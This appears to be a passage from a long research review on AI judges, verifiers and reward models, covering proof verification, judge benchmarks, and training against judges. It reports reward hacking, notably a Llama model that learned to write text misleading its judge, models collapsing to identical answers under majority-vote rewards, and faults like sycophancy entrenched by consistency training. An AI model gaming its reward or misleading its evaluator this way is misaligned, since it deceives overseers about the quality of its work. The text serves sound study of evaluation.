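A program can count matching numerical answers, but two correct proofs of a theorem may not share a sentence. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek therefore had a model check each proof many times. To start, they collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of the proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fatally flawed.

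A judge, which the team calls a verifier, learned to predict these scores. If the expert's score was s and the verifier's was s′, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, provided it used the right format. The verifier could therefore earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but inventing the flaw. To prevent this, experts also scored the verifier's written analyses, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those scores. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs. This increase may partly reflect the verifier learning to satisfy the meta-verifier.

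As the proofs got harder, the experts took longer to check them. The team first gave them the verifier's analyses as an aid and then automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier checks m times whether the problem is real, and the majority decides.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem survives, the proof gets 1. In any other case, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

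A few confirmed objections therefore outweigh any number of approvals. This suits proofs, because errors in them are easy to miss. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a subtle error, a majority of 16 analyses would almost always approve the proof, but there is a 97% chance that at least one finds the error. The meta-verifier is there to catch false alarms. If 5% of analyses raise a false objection to a sound proof, 16 analyses have a 56% chance of producing at least one. The method still fails when the verifier has no chance of seeing an error, because all 16 analyses then approve the proof and it gets full marks.

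In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human annotation entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but they give no figure for the agreement. The finished model provides indirect evidence. Experts gave its proofs 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, and every proof that completely solved its problem had passed all 64 of the model's own checks. This suggests that passing many checks is good evidence of a correct proof on competition problems, but it doesn't show what share of the training labels were right.

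Other projects have measured the quality of automatic grades. In *ProofVerifier* (2026), humans spot-checked small batches of automatic proof labels and agreed with 62% to 100% of them, depending on the model and the problem set. The team accepted a batch with 92% agreement and rejected one with 87%, so a few dozen human verdicts per batch were enough to keep out the worst labels. In *QED* (2026), an AI verifier accepted 17 of 214 attempted proofs in research mathematics, and experts later accepted all 17. With so few cases, the true share of accepted proofs that are wrong could still be as high as one in six.

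Results are worse on proofs chosen to be difficult. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes 888 university-level proofs written by models and labelled by experts with doctoral-level training. The table shows how well several models from the first half of 2026 judged these proofs when they checked each one once.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
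|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

The team had favoured proofs that a verifier judged inconsistently across repeated checks, so ordinary proofs should be easier to grade, and newer models may do better. But if Claude Opus 4.8 misses the same errors every time, checking again won't help. Kong and colleagues trained their own verifier and accepted a proof only if it passed all eight checks. They report that the verifier graded much more accurately than GPT-5.5, but they had trained it on about 2,000 expert annotations.

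### Improvement followed by collapse

The clearest evidence about blind spots comes from training models to solve problems with their own agreement as the reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. On two sets of training problems, the model's best results were about as good as those from training on the true answers. On a third set, of 17,398 problems, its accuracy on new tests rose for 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply while its reward jumped, because it had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem.

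*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that was asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 g of water. The model correctly worked out 68.4 g but then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the mechanism. If p is the probability of the majority answer, one update can raise it at most to

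p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

β controls how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. The formula multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, an answer with a probability of 40% can rise to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula, so a wrong majority grows just as fast as a right one. He and colleagues prove that, if the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 1.

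They also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a related reward based on its confidence. The model's answer switched between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, its confidence increased in the answer it already preferred. With majority voting, performance eventually declined in nearly every setting they tried, and the most stable setting lasted about 1,000 steps.

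Stability also depends on the number of training problems. Training on 128 or fewer stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Wrong labels are not always harmful, since in one run with 32 problems the model improved on other tests even though almost all the majority answers were wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes it as unsettled when such training works, and examines whether the errors in a batch have a common component. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) provides evidence that they do when training collapses. Removing the part of the training signal shared across problems prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it caused collapse again.

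A judge can learn a similar shortcut. If it always picks the first answer, its verdicts agree perfectly and a majority reward gives it the maximum score. The judge in Meta-Rewarding drifted towards high scores and first positions, which looks like a milder version of this. The both-orders filter in the image study blocks the first-answer shortcut, but it wouldn't block a steady preference for longer answers, which favours the same answer in either order. The image judge also trained for only four rounds on selected judgments, which gave it less chance to exploit its labels than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning would have.

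### Consistent faults and outside checks

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested which faults persist when a model is trained to be consistent with itself. They deliberately gave open models one of four faults, then applied seven methods of consistency training. Cheating on tests became less common in 63% of runs, but sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, became less common in only 25%. Africa and Mani suggest that the cheating took many forms and was easily disrupted, while the sycophantic models answered in much the same way every time.

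The faults were artificial, and sycophancy barely changed on average in models that had already been through ordinary chatbot training. But the same concern applies to judges. The models in Epoch AI's study that preferred their own output to better human work might do so every time they compare the two. A vote among their judgments would then turn that preference into the label.

Votes from different models can help if those models make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), training a small model to match its own majority answers raised its score on a mathematics test by 1.5 points. Training it to match the consensus of other models raised the score by 4.5 points, and training it to match the correct answers raised it by 5.5. A stronger model gained about 9 points from either its own majority or the consensus, with the consensus slightly better.

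Other safeguards check the vote. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers to a question with answers to a rephrased version, which made training more stable. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. *JURY-RL* (2026) describes a stricter method that rewards the majority answer only if the proof checker Lean verifies it. Lean checks only one answer per problem, and a popular wrong answer gets no reward, but the method works only for questions that can be stated formally.

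## Testing a judge without human preferences

Developers need to test a judge whatever labels they trained it on, and test sets go out of date too. In the shelf-life experiment, an old test set often favoured the judge that was worse at grading newer answers. Once researchers publish a test set, its questions and answers can also enter the training data of later models, which then score higher without judging any better. Tan and colleagues suspect that this happened with the reasoning pairs in RewardBench, on which the best model scored up to 97%, because many developers train reward models on one of the datasets the pairs come from.

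A judge tested against human labels also loses points when it is right and the labellers are wrong. Testing against correctness avoids this. As in training on checkable questions, a program marks the answers, and the judge scores a point for picking the correct one, whichever one people prefer. Developers can also make new pairs of answers from the same questions whenever a new model comes out.

### How JudgeBench makes its pairs

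Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from hard questions with known answers. The knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, the reasoning and mathematics questions from LiveBench, a regularly updated test of language models, and the coding questions from programming contests. The team turned them into pairs as follows:

1. GPT-4o answered each question several times.
2. A program marked the answers, and a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, marked them again. The team discarded answers on which the two disagreed.
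3. The team dropped every question that GPT-4o had always got right or always got wrong.
4. For each remaining question, it paired a right answer with a wrong one.

The double marking was necessary because the program sometimes rejected a correct answer over its format. A judge could have learned to pick the normally formatted answer without checking anything.

The result was 350 pairs: 154 in general knowledge, 98 in reasoning, 56 in mathematics and 42 in coding. The judge sees each pair in both orders. It gets the pair right if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as wrong.

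Tan and colleagues describe scores near 50% as little better than guessing. That description fits a judge that picks the same answer in both orders for an irrelevant reason, such as the answer's length, but a judge that flipped a coin for each order would score only about 25%.

The method assumes that a model which can't answer a question reliably will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This held overall for GPT-4o, which solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. It held less well within subjects. In mathematics, GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the questions but judged 75.0% of the pairs correctly, while in coding it solved 73.8% and judged 59.5% correctly.

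### Why one model writes both answers

Taking both answers from one model, as in the shelf-life experiment, stops a judge from scoring well just by recognising the stronger model. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *From Calculation to Adjudication* that judges of that period tended to favour the stronger model. They had open models solve mathematics problems and judge one another's answers, and looked at cases where only one of the two answers was right. The judges did well when the right answer came from the generally stronger model, but were often right less than 20% of the time when it came from the weaker one.

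Simple features of the language, such as common sequences of word types, also predicted 70% to 75% of verdicts, which suggests that judges partly went by style. Another reason could be shared mistakes, since a problem that misleads a strong model may mislead a strong judge in the same way.

The best judges of 2026 seem much harder to sway with style. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on RM-Bench. The model was right 91.8% of the time when both answers had the same style and 90.1% when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

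Using a single answering model has a cost, because every question in JudgeBench is one that GPT-4o found difficult. This puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage as a judge. To measure the bias, Tan and colleagues made another 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Judge | GPT-4o's answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

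Claude lost 19.5 points when it judged pairs of its own answers instead of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o lost 2.7 points on the same switch, even though it was no longer judging its own answers, so Claude's pairs were probably harder. If they were equally harder for both judges, the two models' disadvantages on their own pairs add up to about 17 points. That is enough to reverse a ranking, so a fair comparison has to leave out the model that wrote the answers or use pairs from several models.

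### Judge scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, judges were poor at marking difficult mathematics. In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo mark single answers, some its own and some from Claude 3 Opus, as right or wrong. The questions came from three school mathematics competitions (AMC, AIME and SMC) and from "zebra puzzles", in which the solver uses clues about a row of people to work out who has which attribute. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were wrong. The figure in brackets is the error rate of a judge that marks every answer right or every answer wrong, whichever produces fewer errors.

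| Questions | GPT-4 Turbo's answers | Claude 3 Opus's answers |
|---|---|---|
| AMC | 38.0% (46.0%) | 38.8% (44.0%) |
| AIME | 21.4% (13.8%) | 10.3% (6.9%) |
| SMC | 35.3% (29.4%) | 29.4% (41.2%) |
| Zebra puzzles | 42.0% (38.0%) | 46.0% (34.0%) |

The AIME error rates look low only because nearly all the answers were wrong, and a judge that rejected every answer would have made fewer errors. In five of the eight cases, GPT-4 Turbo did worse than a judge that always gave the same verdict would have. The question sets were small, and White and colleagues call the study preliminary, but it helps explain why they built LiveBench without AI judges.

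Scores have risen quickly since then. These are results on JudgeBench's 350 original pairs:

| Judge | Year of test | Score | Orders that had to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 56.6% | Both |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 64.3% | Both |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 75.4% | Both |
| o3-mini, high effort | 2025 | 80.9% | Both |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | 88.9% | One |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 90.9% | One |
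| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 93.1% | One |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 93.1% | One |

The 2026 figures come from Li and colleagues, who ran these judges at low reasoning effort. Their measure is more lenient, but this makes little difference for GPT-6 Astra. It changed its verdict on only 0.9% of pairs when the answers were swapped, so it would score at least 92.2% if it had to choose correctly in both orders. It also scored 94.7% on 170 of the pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On logic puzzles, it picked the right answer 95.9% of the time, although choosing between two answers is easier than grading a single answer.

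The judges at the top of the table are general-purpose models that reason before giving a verdict. The largest version of J1, which was trained specifically as a judge, scored 60.0%. Much of the progress on this test therefore seems to have come from better models rather than better judge training, though nobody has published results from applying J1's method to a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra.

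JudgeBench can no longer reliably separate the best judges, because so few errors are left and the standard error is about 1.4 points. GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the answer key on 24 pairs, and some of those may not be real errors. Li's team had a person check disputed pairs without seeing the labels or the verdicts. On nine pairs, a cheaper judge, JEV, matched the answer key and GPT-6 Astra did not, but the person clearly agreed with JEV on at most one of them. JudgeBench's questions and answers have also been public since 2024, so current models may have seen them in training.

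### Harder pairs for code

By early 2025, o3-mini was already getting all 42 of JudgeBench's coding pairs right. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, applied nearly the same method to 1,055 contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025, with stronger models writing the answers. The test has 5,352 pairs in three tasks, and the judge has to decide without running any code:

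- **Code generation (2,103 pairs).** The judge sees two programs for the same problem. One passes every test and the other fails at least one.
- **Code repair (2,409 pairs).** The judge sees a faulty program, its error message and two attempted fixes.
- **Unit tests (840 pairs).** The judge sees two tests, each with an input and an expected output. In one of them, the expected output is wrong.

The scores below are percentages averaged over both orders, so guessing gives 50%. The last column is the average of the three tasks.

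| Judge | Generation | Repair | Unit tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 67.1 | 69.6 | 66.4 | 67.7 |
| RM-R1 32B | 65.8 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 62.6 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 56.4 |

These are 2025 scores, and the judges that lead on JudgeBench today would probably do better, but the comparison between trained and untrained judges is still useful. RM-R1 32B, which is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B trained further as a judge, scored five points lower than the original model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that judges' training data contain too little code and mostly reflect general preferences. The Self-Taught Evaluator, trained on constructed pairs, scored only six points above chance. Jiang and colleagues didn't test its starting model, so the result doesn't show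 whether the training helped.

Swapping the order of the answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the programs. In a harder version of the test, a judge had to prefer a correct program to every incorrect one among five attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this on 81.9% of problems when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the programs, but on only 42.5% when Gemini wrote them itself. Most of that gap probably isn't due to Gemini judging its own work, because other judges also found Gemini's mistakes harder to spot. Claude 4 Sonnet's score, for example, fell from 73.5% to 44.3%.

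### How the supply of pairs shrinks

Because a pair needs both a right and a wrong answer, stronger models tend to supply fewer pairs. For code generation, Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied 430 pairs, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied 256. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied 325, and Claude 4 Opus supplied 200. One exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is weaker than Flash but supplied only 389, perhaps because there were more problems it never got right.

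The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model answers a question k times, each time with the same chance p of being right, and the attempts are independent. The question is useless if every answer is right, which has probability pᵏ, or if every answer is wrong, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that it yields a pair is therefore

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

The figures below illustrate the formula and don't describe any particular model.

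| Chance of a right answer | Usable questions, 8 answers each | Usable questions, 64 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 57% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 6% |

When p is close to 1, the chance is roughly k(1 − p). If a new model makes a tenth as many errors, a developer needs about ten times as many answers per question to get the same number of pairs.

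Even this is optimistic, because the formula uses the same p for every question. Real questions differ in difficulty, which reduces the number of usable questions for a given average success rate. At the extreme, a model that always gets the same 90% of questions right and the other 10% wrong supplies no pairs, whereas according to the table 57% of questions would supply one.

Sampling more answers doesn't make the test harder. If a model gets a question right 99% of the time, its wrong answers are rare slips, and a judge of similar ability can usually solve the problem itself and see which answer is wrong. The test can therefore keep up with improving models only while harder questions with known answers exist.

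Some questions come from new contests and exams. White and colleagues planned to replace about a sixth of LiveBench's questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest, and to keep the new ones private for a month. But people write these questions for other people, so models may eventually get nearly all of them right.

Programs can also generate problems that are easier to create than to solve. For some of LiveBench's questions, a program generates a random function and differentiates it, and the model being tested must integrate the result. The original function provides the answer, so the program doesn't have to solve the problem, and it can make harder problems by starting from more complicated functions. Such problems cover only a narrow range of skills. Proof checkers cover more of mathematics and can check proofs of previously unproved statements, but they need a formal statement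 that accurately expresses the original one.

### Tests that mix different kinds of label

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which supplied two of the tests of J1, measures judges against human votes and correctness separately. Its correctness pairs cover general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following, and the same model wrote both answers in each pair. In Li's study, GPT-6 Astra got 88.2% of 400 correctness pairs right. Separate scores are useful because a judge can improve on one and not the other, as the 70B version of J1 did.

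RewardBench 2 also avoids human preference votes, but it uses several sources of ground truth. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased requests from chatbot users, which makes leaks less likely. Malik and colleagues labelled the answers differently in each of its six parts:

| Part | Prompts | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree on whether an answer is accurate |
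| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | A majority vote among answers, checked by a person |
| Safety | 450 | A model applies a written rubric, and a person checks the result |
| Focus | 495 | The worse answers reply to slightly altered prompts |
| Ties | 102 | People write the questions with help from models, and check the answers |

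In the Ties part, a question such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several right answers. A good reward model should score all of them above every wrong answer without strongly preferring one right answer to another. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties because the judges it tests have to pick a single best answer. On the other parts, guessing scores 25%.

The best score in Malik's 2025 comparison was 84.1%, from a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5%. When Li and colleagues used 100 of Malik's prompts in 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 75% and another small Skywork model scored 79%. With so few prompts, the four-point difference could easily be due to chance. The close result is still surprising, because GPT-6 Astra beat the same Skywork model by 22 points on JudgeBench.

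One explanation is that RewardBench 2 depends less on solving hard problems. Wrong labels may also be lowering strong judges' scores. Li's team found this on HaluEval, an older test that asks whether an answer fits the supplied evidence. They checked 26 answers on which both GPT-6 Astra and JEV were scored as wrong, and for 24 of them the evidence didn't support the label. RewardBench 2's factuality labels depend on agreement between two models, with only spot checks by people, so some of them could be wrong too. Checking the prompts that GPT-6 Astra got wrong would help decide between these explanations.

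### What correctness tests leave out

White and colleagues acknowledge that LiveBench can't score a request such as "write a travel guide to Hawaii", because there is no correct answer to check against. For the same reason, a correctness test can't measure how well a judge assesses taste, tone and most open-ended work.

A high score on such a test may be a poor guide to these things. JEV, the cheaper judge in Li's study, is a commercial service that returns only a verdict and its probability. It was 14.6 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra on JudgeBench, but both scored 92.5% on RewardBench, and JEV was about two points ahead on questions of chat quality. A human check of their disagreements on 400 RewardBench pairs favoured GPT-6 Astra by three points, so the two judges may not be quite equal there. But a developer who used JudgeBench scores to choose a judge for ordinary chat would pick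 GPT-6 Astra, expecting a far larger advantage than that, and would pay 277 times as much per verdict.

Judges' scores also seem less stable when there is no answer to check. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini grade the same answers on 13 numerical scales and converted the results to a range of 0 to 100. Switching from the 0-to-5 scale to another moved the score by more than 10 points in 11.8% of cases on tasks with checkable answers and in 19.9% on tasks that called for more judgement. The comparison doesn't separate the two kinds of task cleanly, because the second group included IFEval, which had the highest rate of all even though a program can check whether its instructions were followed.

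Even factual accuracy is hard to judge in free text. Li and colleagues showed judges 200 general chatbot answers that people had labelled for made-up content. GPT-5.4 had scored 90.9% on JudgeBench, but it agreed with only 56.0% of these labels, where guessing would give 50%. Its average confidence was 96%. Some of the labels may be wrong, but a JudgeBench score clearly can't replace a test on this kind of text.

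Tests that check only whether a judge's verdict is correct can miss faults in its reasoning, as can rewards for correct verdicts. ProcessBench and PRMBench test whether a judge can find where a mathematical solution goes wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends reporting scores for finding errors alongside accuracy on final answers, since the two measure different things.

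Safety is a partial exception because people can write rules for it and check whether a judge applies them, though someone still has to choose the rules. Malik and colleagues deliberately kept RewardBench 2 conservative on requests where users might disagree about what a model should do. Its safety score therefore measures how well a judge follows widely accepted rules more than how well it handles disputed cases.

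## When a model is trained against the judge

The answers in a test set stay fixed, but when a judge supplies the reward in training, the model's answers change in response to its verdicts. After a few hundred steps, the model may write answers unlike any the judge learned from, so the judge's training data can become outdated within one run as well as between model generations.

The answers also change in a particular direction. A judge's score has two parts:

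score = quality + error

Training makes high-scoring answers more common, whether the high score comes from the answer's quality or from the judge's error. Suppose a judge gives an extra point on a ten-point scale to any answer that ends with a confident summary. Adding a summary is easier than finding a better solution, so the model will probably learn to add one every time. The judge's average error then grows to a full point, although the judge hasn't changed. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward keeps rising while the quality it should measure stalls or falls.

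### Fresh human labels during training

One response is to keep labelling while the model trains. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training the reward model and the system it rewards at the same time, with a person giving feedback throughout. The person can't grade every attempt, because a system of that period could take weeks to learn a single Atari game. So the reward model does most of the grading, and the person's feedback keeps it up to date.

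Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tested how much this matters for text. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue stories in a given style and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers chose the best of four outputs. In the offline version, they saw only the original model's outputs. In the online version, they also saw outputs from the model as it trained, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times along the way. The same group of labellers then chose between the finished models' outputs:

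| Task | Labels used | Preferred online | Preferred offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive story continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive story continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Online labels made no real difference to style, which the team suggests takes very little data to learn. They did seem to help with summaries. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts, but its detailed results give 64%.) The summary results are less certain than they look, because training runs varied a lot. On Reddit posts, for instance, the online model with 60,000 labels lost 40–60 to one with 30,000.

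Fresh labels kept the reward model in line with the labellers but couldn't correct the labellers' mistakes. The online model copied 71% of its sentences whole when summarising Reddit posts and 98% when summarising news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. Copying kept the summaries accurate, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were using it as a quick sign of accuracy and that the model had learned to copy for this reason.

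Online labelling was also hard to run. A bug in any part stopped the whole system, and by the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's labels. The team recommended labelling a batch of outputs, training against a fixed reward model, then labelling the new outputs and repeating. Meta's work on AI characters roughly follows this pattern, with a new reward model for each batch of comparisons.

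### Ordinary judges and reasoning judges

Liu and colleagues studied what happens when nobody updates the judge. To track a model's real progress, they needed a ground truth they could consult thousands of times, so they used the open model gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge. It scored each answer from 0 to 9, and they used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

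The ordinary judges learned to output only a score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, then trained by reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (predicted score − gold-standard score)² / 81

A judge whose score was off by three points still earned a reward of 0.89. Malformed scores earned −1, and most of the improvement at this stage came from getting the format right.

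The team then used the judges to train Llama 3.1 8B and two small Qwen models for up to 1,200 steps. The gold-standard judge periodically scored each model's answers to 1,000 prompts that the model hadn't trained on.

Most models trained against the ordinary judges eventually earned the maximum reward of 9, but their gold-standard scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it. The team also tried a common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour, but none of the four strengths they tested stopped the reward hacking.

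Models trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges earned high scores from the gold-standard judge as well. Their scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The judges' results on a fixed test did little to predict this difference. The table shows how closely some of the judges matched the gold-standard judge's scores on that test, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

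| Judge | Agreement on fixed test | Gold-standard scores after training against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement was one of the failures. It used rubrics written by the gold-standard judge, so a good rubric didn't protect an ordinary judge from reward hacking either. The 4B reasoning judge, one of the two apparent successes, had the lowest agreement of the five.

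### What lay behind the high scores

When the team read the answers, they found that the success was false. The Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked and had instead learned to write text that misled the judge into giving high marks. It did this consistently in the 100 or so examples the team inspected. The judge was already instructed to give very poor marks to answers crafted to win a high score. Even after the team rewrote the instructions several times, the gold-standard judge didn't catch the problem.

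Both kinds of judge had therefore led to reward hacking. The ordinary judges had faults that the gold-standard judge didn't share, so its scores exposed the hacking. The reasoning judges had probably picked up the gold-standard judge's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning. This would explain why training with the 8B reasoning judge that skipped the imitation stage led to low gold-standard scores. It would also explain why longer imitated reasoning raised those scores. Models trained with a judge that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning scored higher than those trained with judges that wrote about 40 or 200.

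Using a different judge, GPT-4.1, didn't expose the problem. On Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, the Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to o3 at 92.4%, though it scored only 39.1% on the harder prompts. Another Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, and it too had learned to mislead the judge. GPT-4.1 had played no part in training either model, and Arena-Hard's prompts were different from those used in training.

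The trained Qwen models didn't do as well on Arena-Hard, so the effect wasn't universal. The judges also date from 2025, and this year's may be harder to mislead. But a developer who relied on scores from two separate AI judges would have concluded that a small, old model had become one of the best writers available, when reading a handful of its answers would have shown that it hadn't.

### Spending a few labels on new answers

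Keeping a judge current doesn't have to mean labelling tens of thousands of new answers. Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, describe a way to spread a small label budget across a training run:

1. The team trains a reward model and the model that will write answers on 1,600 labelled pairs.
2. The writing model produces pairs of new answers. The reward model picks the better answer in each pair, and the writing model learns from these choices by DPO.
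3. At intervals, a trusted source labels a few of the new pairs. These are usually the ones to which the reward model gave the closest scores, since it is least sure about them.
4. The new labels update both models, and the process returns to step 2.

In the main experiments, the trusted source supplied 1,000 to 4,000 labels during training, and the reward model labelled 16 to 32 pairs for each one.

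To show why the updates matter, Singhal and colleagues also trained reward models on 50,000 pairs from the original writing model and didn't update them afterward. On most tasks, the fixed reward model became less accurate at comparing the writing model's new answers. At some points its accuracy was only about 50%, no better than guessing, which made it nearly useless for training. D2PO's reward models saw at most 5,600 trusted labels in total, but they stayed better than chance and sometimes improved during the run.

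On one task, the writing model had to fit as many words as possible from a list of 30 into a short answer. D2PO needed 100 new labels to reach a score that took 300 when the writing model learned from trusted labels alone. On an arithmetic task, D2PO had no clear advantage.

Using the writing model as its own judge was less reliable, probably because its mistaken labels fed back into its judgment, whereas D2PO's separate reward model learned only from trusted labels. Training failed on two of the four artificial tasks and went poorly on a third, though this version did best on the fourth.

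None of those trusted labels came from people. A formula supplied them on the artificial tasks, and GPT-4 or an existing reward model supplied them in two tests on ordinary chat prompts. With 500 new GPT-4 labels, which cost about $60 per run, D2PO raised the model's scores from GPT-4 more than training on the labels alone did. Results on AlpacaEval, an outside test, were mixed. When GPT-4 supplied the labels, D2PO won 8.3% of comparisons, against 6.4% for training on the labels alone. When the reward model supplied them, D2PO won 6.3%, against 10.4%. The method seems to help a model score well with whatever source supplies the labels, which is useful only if that source is right.

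The models were also old and small. The chat tests used Llama 2 7B, and the artificial tasks used models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. A stronger reward model might stay accurate for longer, but a stronger writing model might also find the reward model's weaknesses sooner.

### Adapting a reward model without new labels

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method meant to avoid the need for new labels. It uses old answers that have labels and new answers that don't. The method adds a second output, called a critic, to the reward model. The critic learns to tell the old answers from the new ones by the reward model's internal representations of them. The reward model learns to make those representations harder to tell apart, while still ranking the old answers correctly. If this works, good new answers have representations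 like those of good old answers and receive similar scores.

A theorem in the paper gives the reasoning behind the method:

error on new answers ≤ error on old answers + (K / 2) × W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. K limits how sharply the reward can change between similar answers. The goal of training is to make both terms on the right small.

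The team tested DIAL on drift within a run by training Gemma 2B on 227 requests that sound harmful. Some are, and others, such as how to "kill" a Python process, are innocent. The model had to refuse the harmful requests and comply with the rest, and a larger model checked whether it had complied or refused. After each of 20 passes through the requests, the team collected one new answer per request and adapted the reward model to these answers without labelling them. Gemma 2B improved faster this way than with a fixed reward model and did better on requests it hadn't seen. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state. The task was also narrow, and Gemma 2B dates from 2024.

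Wu and Choudhury give figures for larger changes between old and new text, though not for drift during training. They trained a reward model on graded fragments of student essays and had it score whole essays. Its scores correlated with human grades at 0.52 before adaptation and 0.58 after. A reward model trained on graded whole essays reached 0.86. Adaptation therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap, and most of the missing accuracy still depended on labels for the new kind of text.

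A more basic limit is that the critic compares old and new answers without knowing which new ones are good. It could match bad new answers with good old ones, and the reward model would still rank all the old answers correctly. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a risk of this kind. It is especially serious for reward hacking, because an answer that fools the judge already gets a high score. Without a label from somewhere else, DIAL has no evidence that the answer is bad. D2PO can get that evidence if its label source recognises the problem and someone selects the answer for labelling. Choosing the pairs with the closest scores could miss an answer that the reward model confidently scores very highly.

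### How much error training can tolerate

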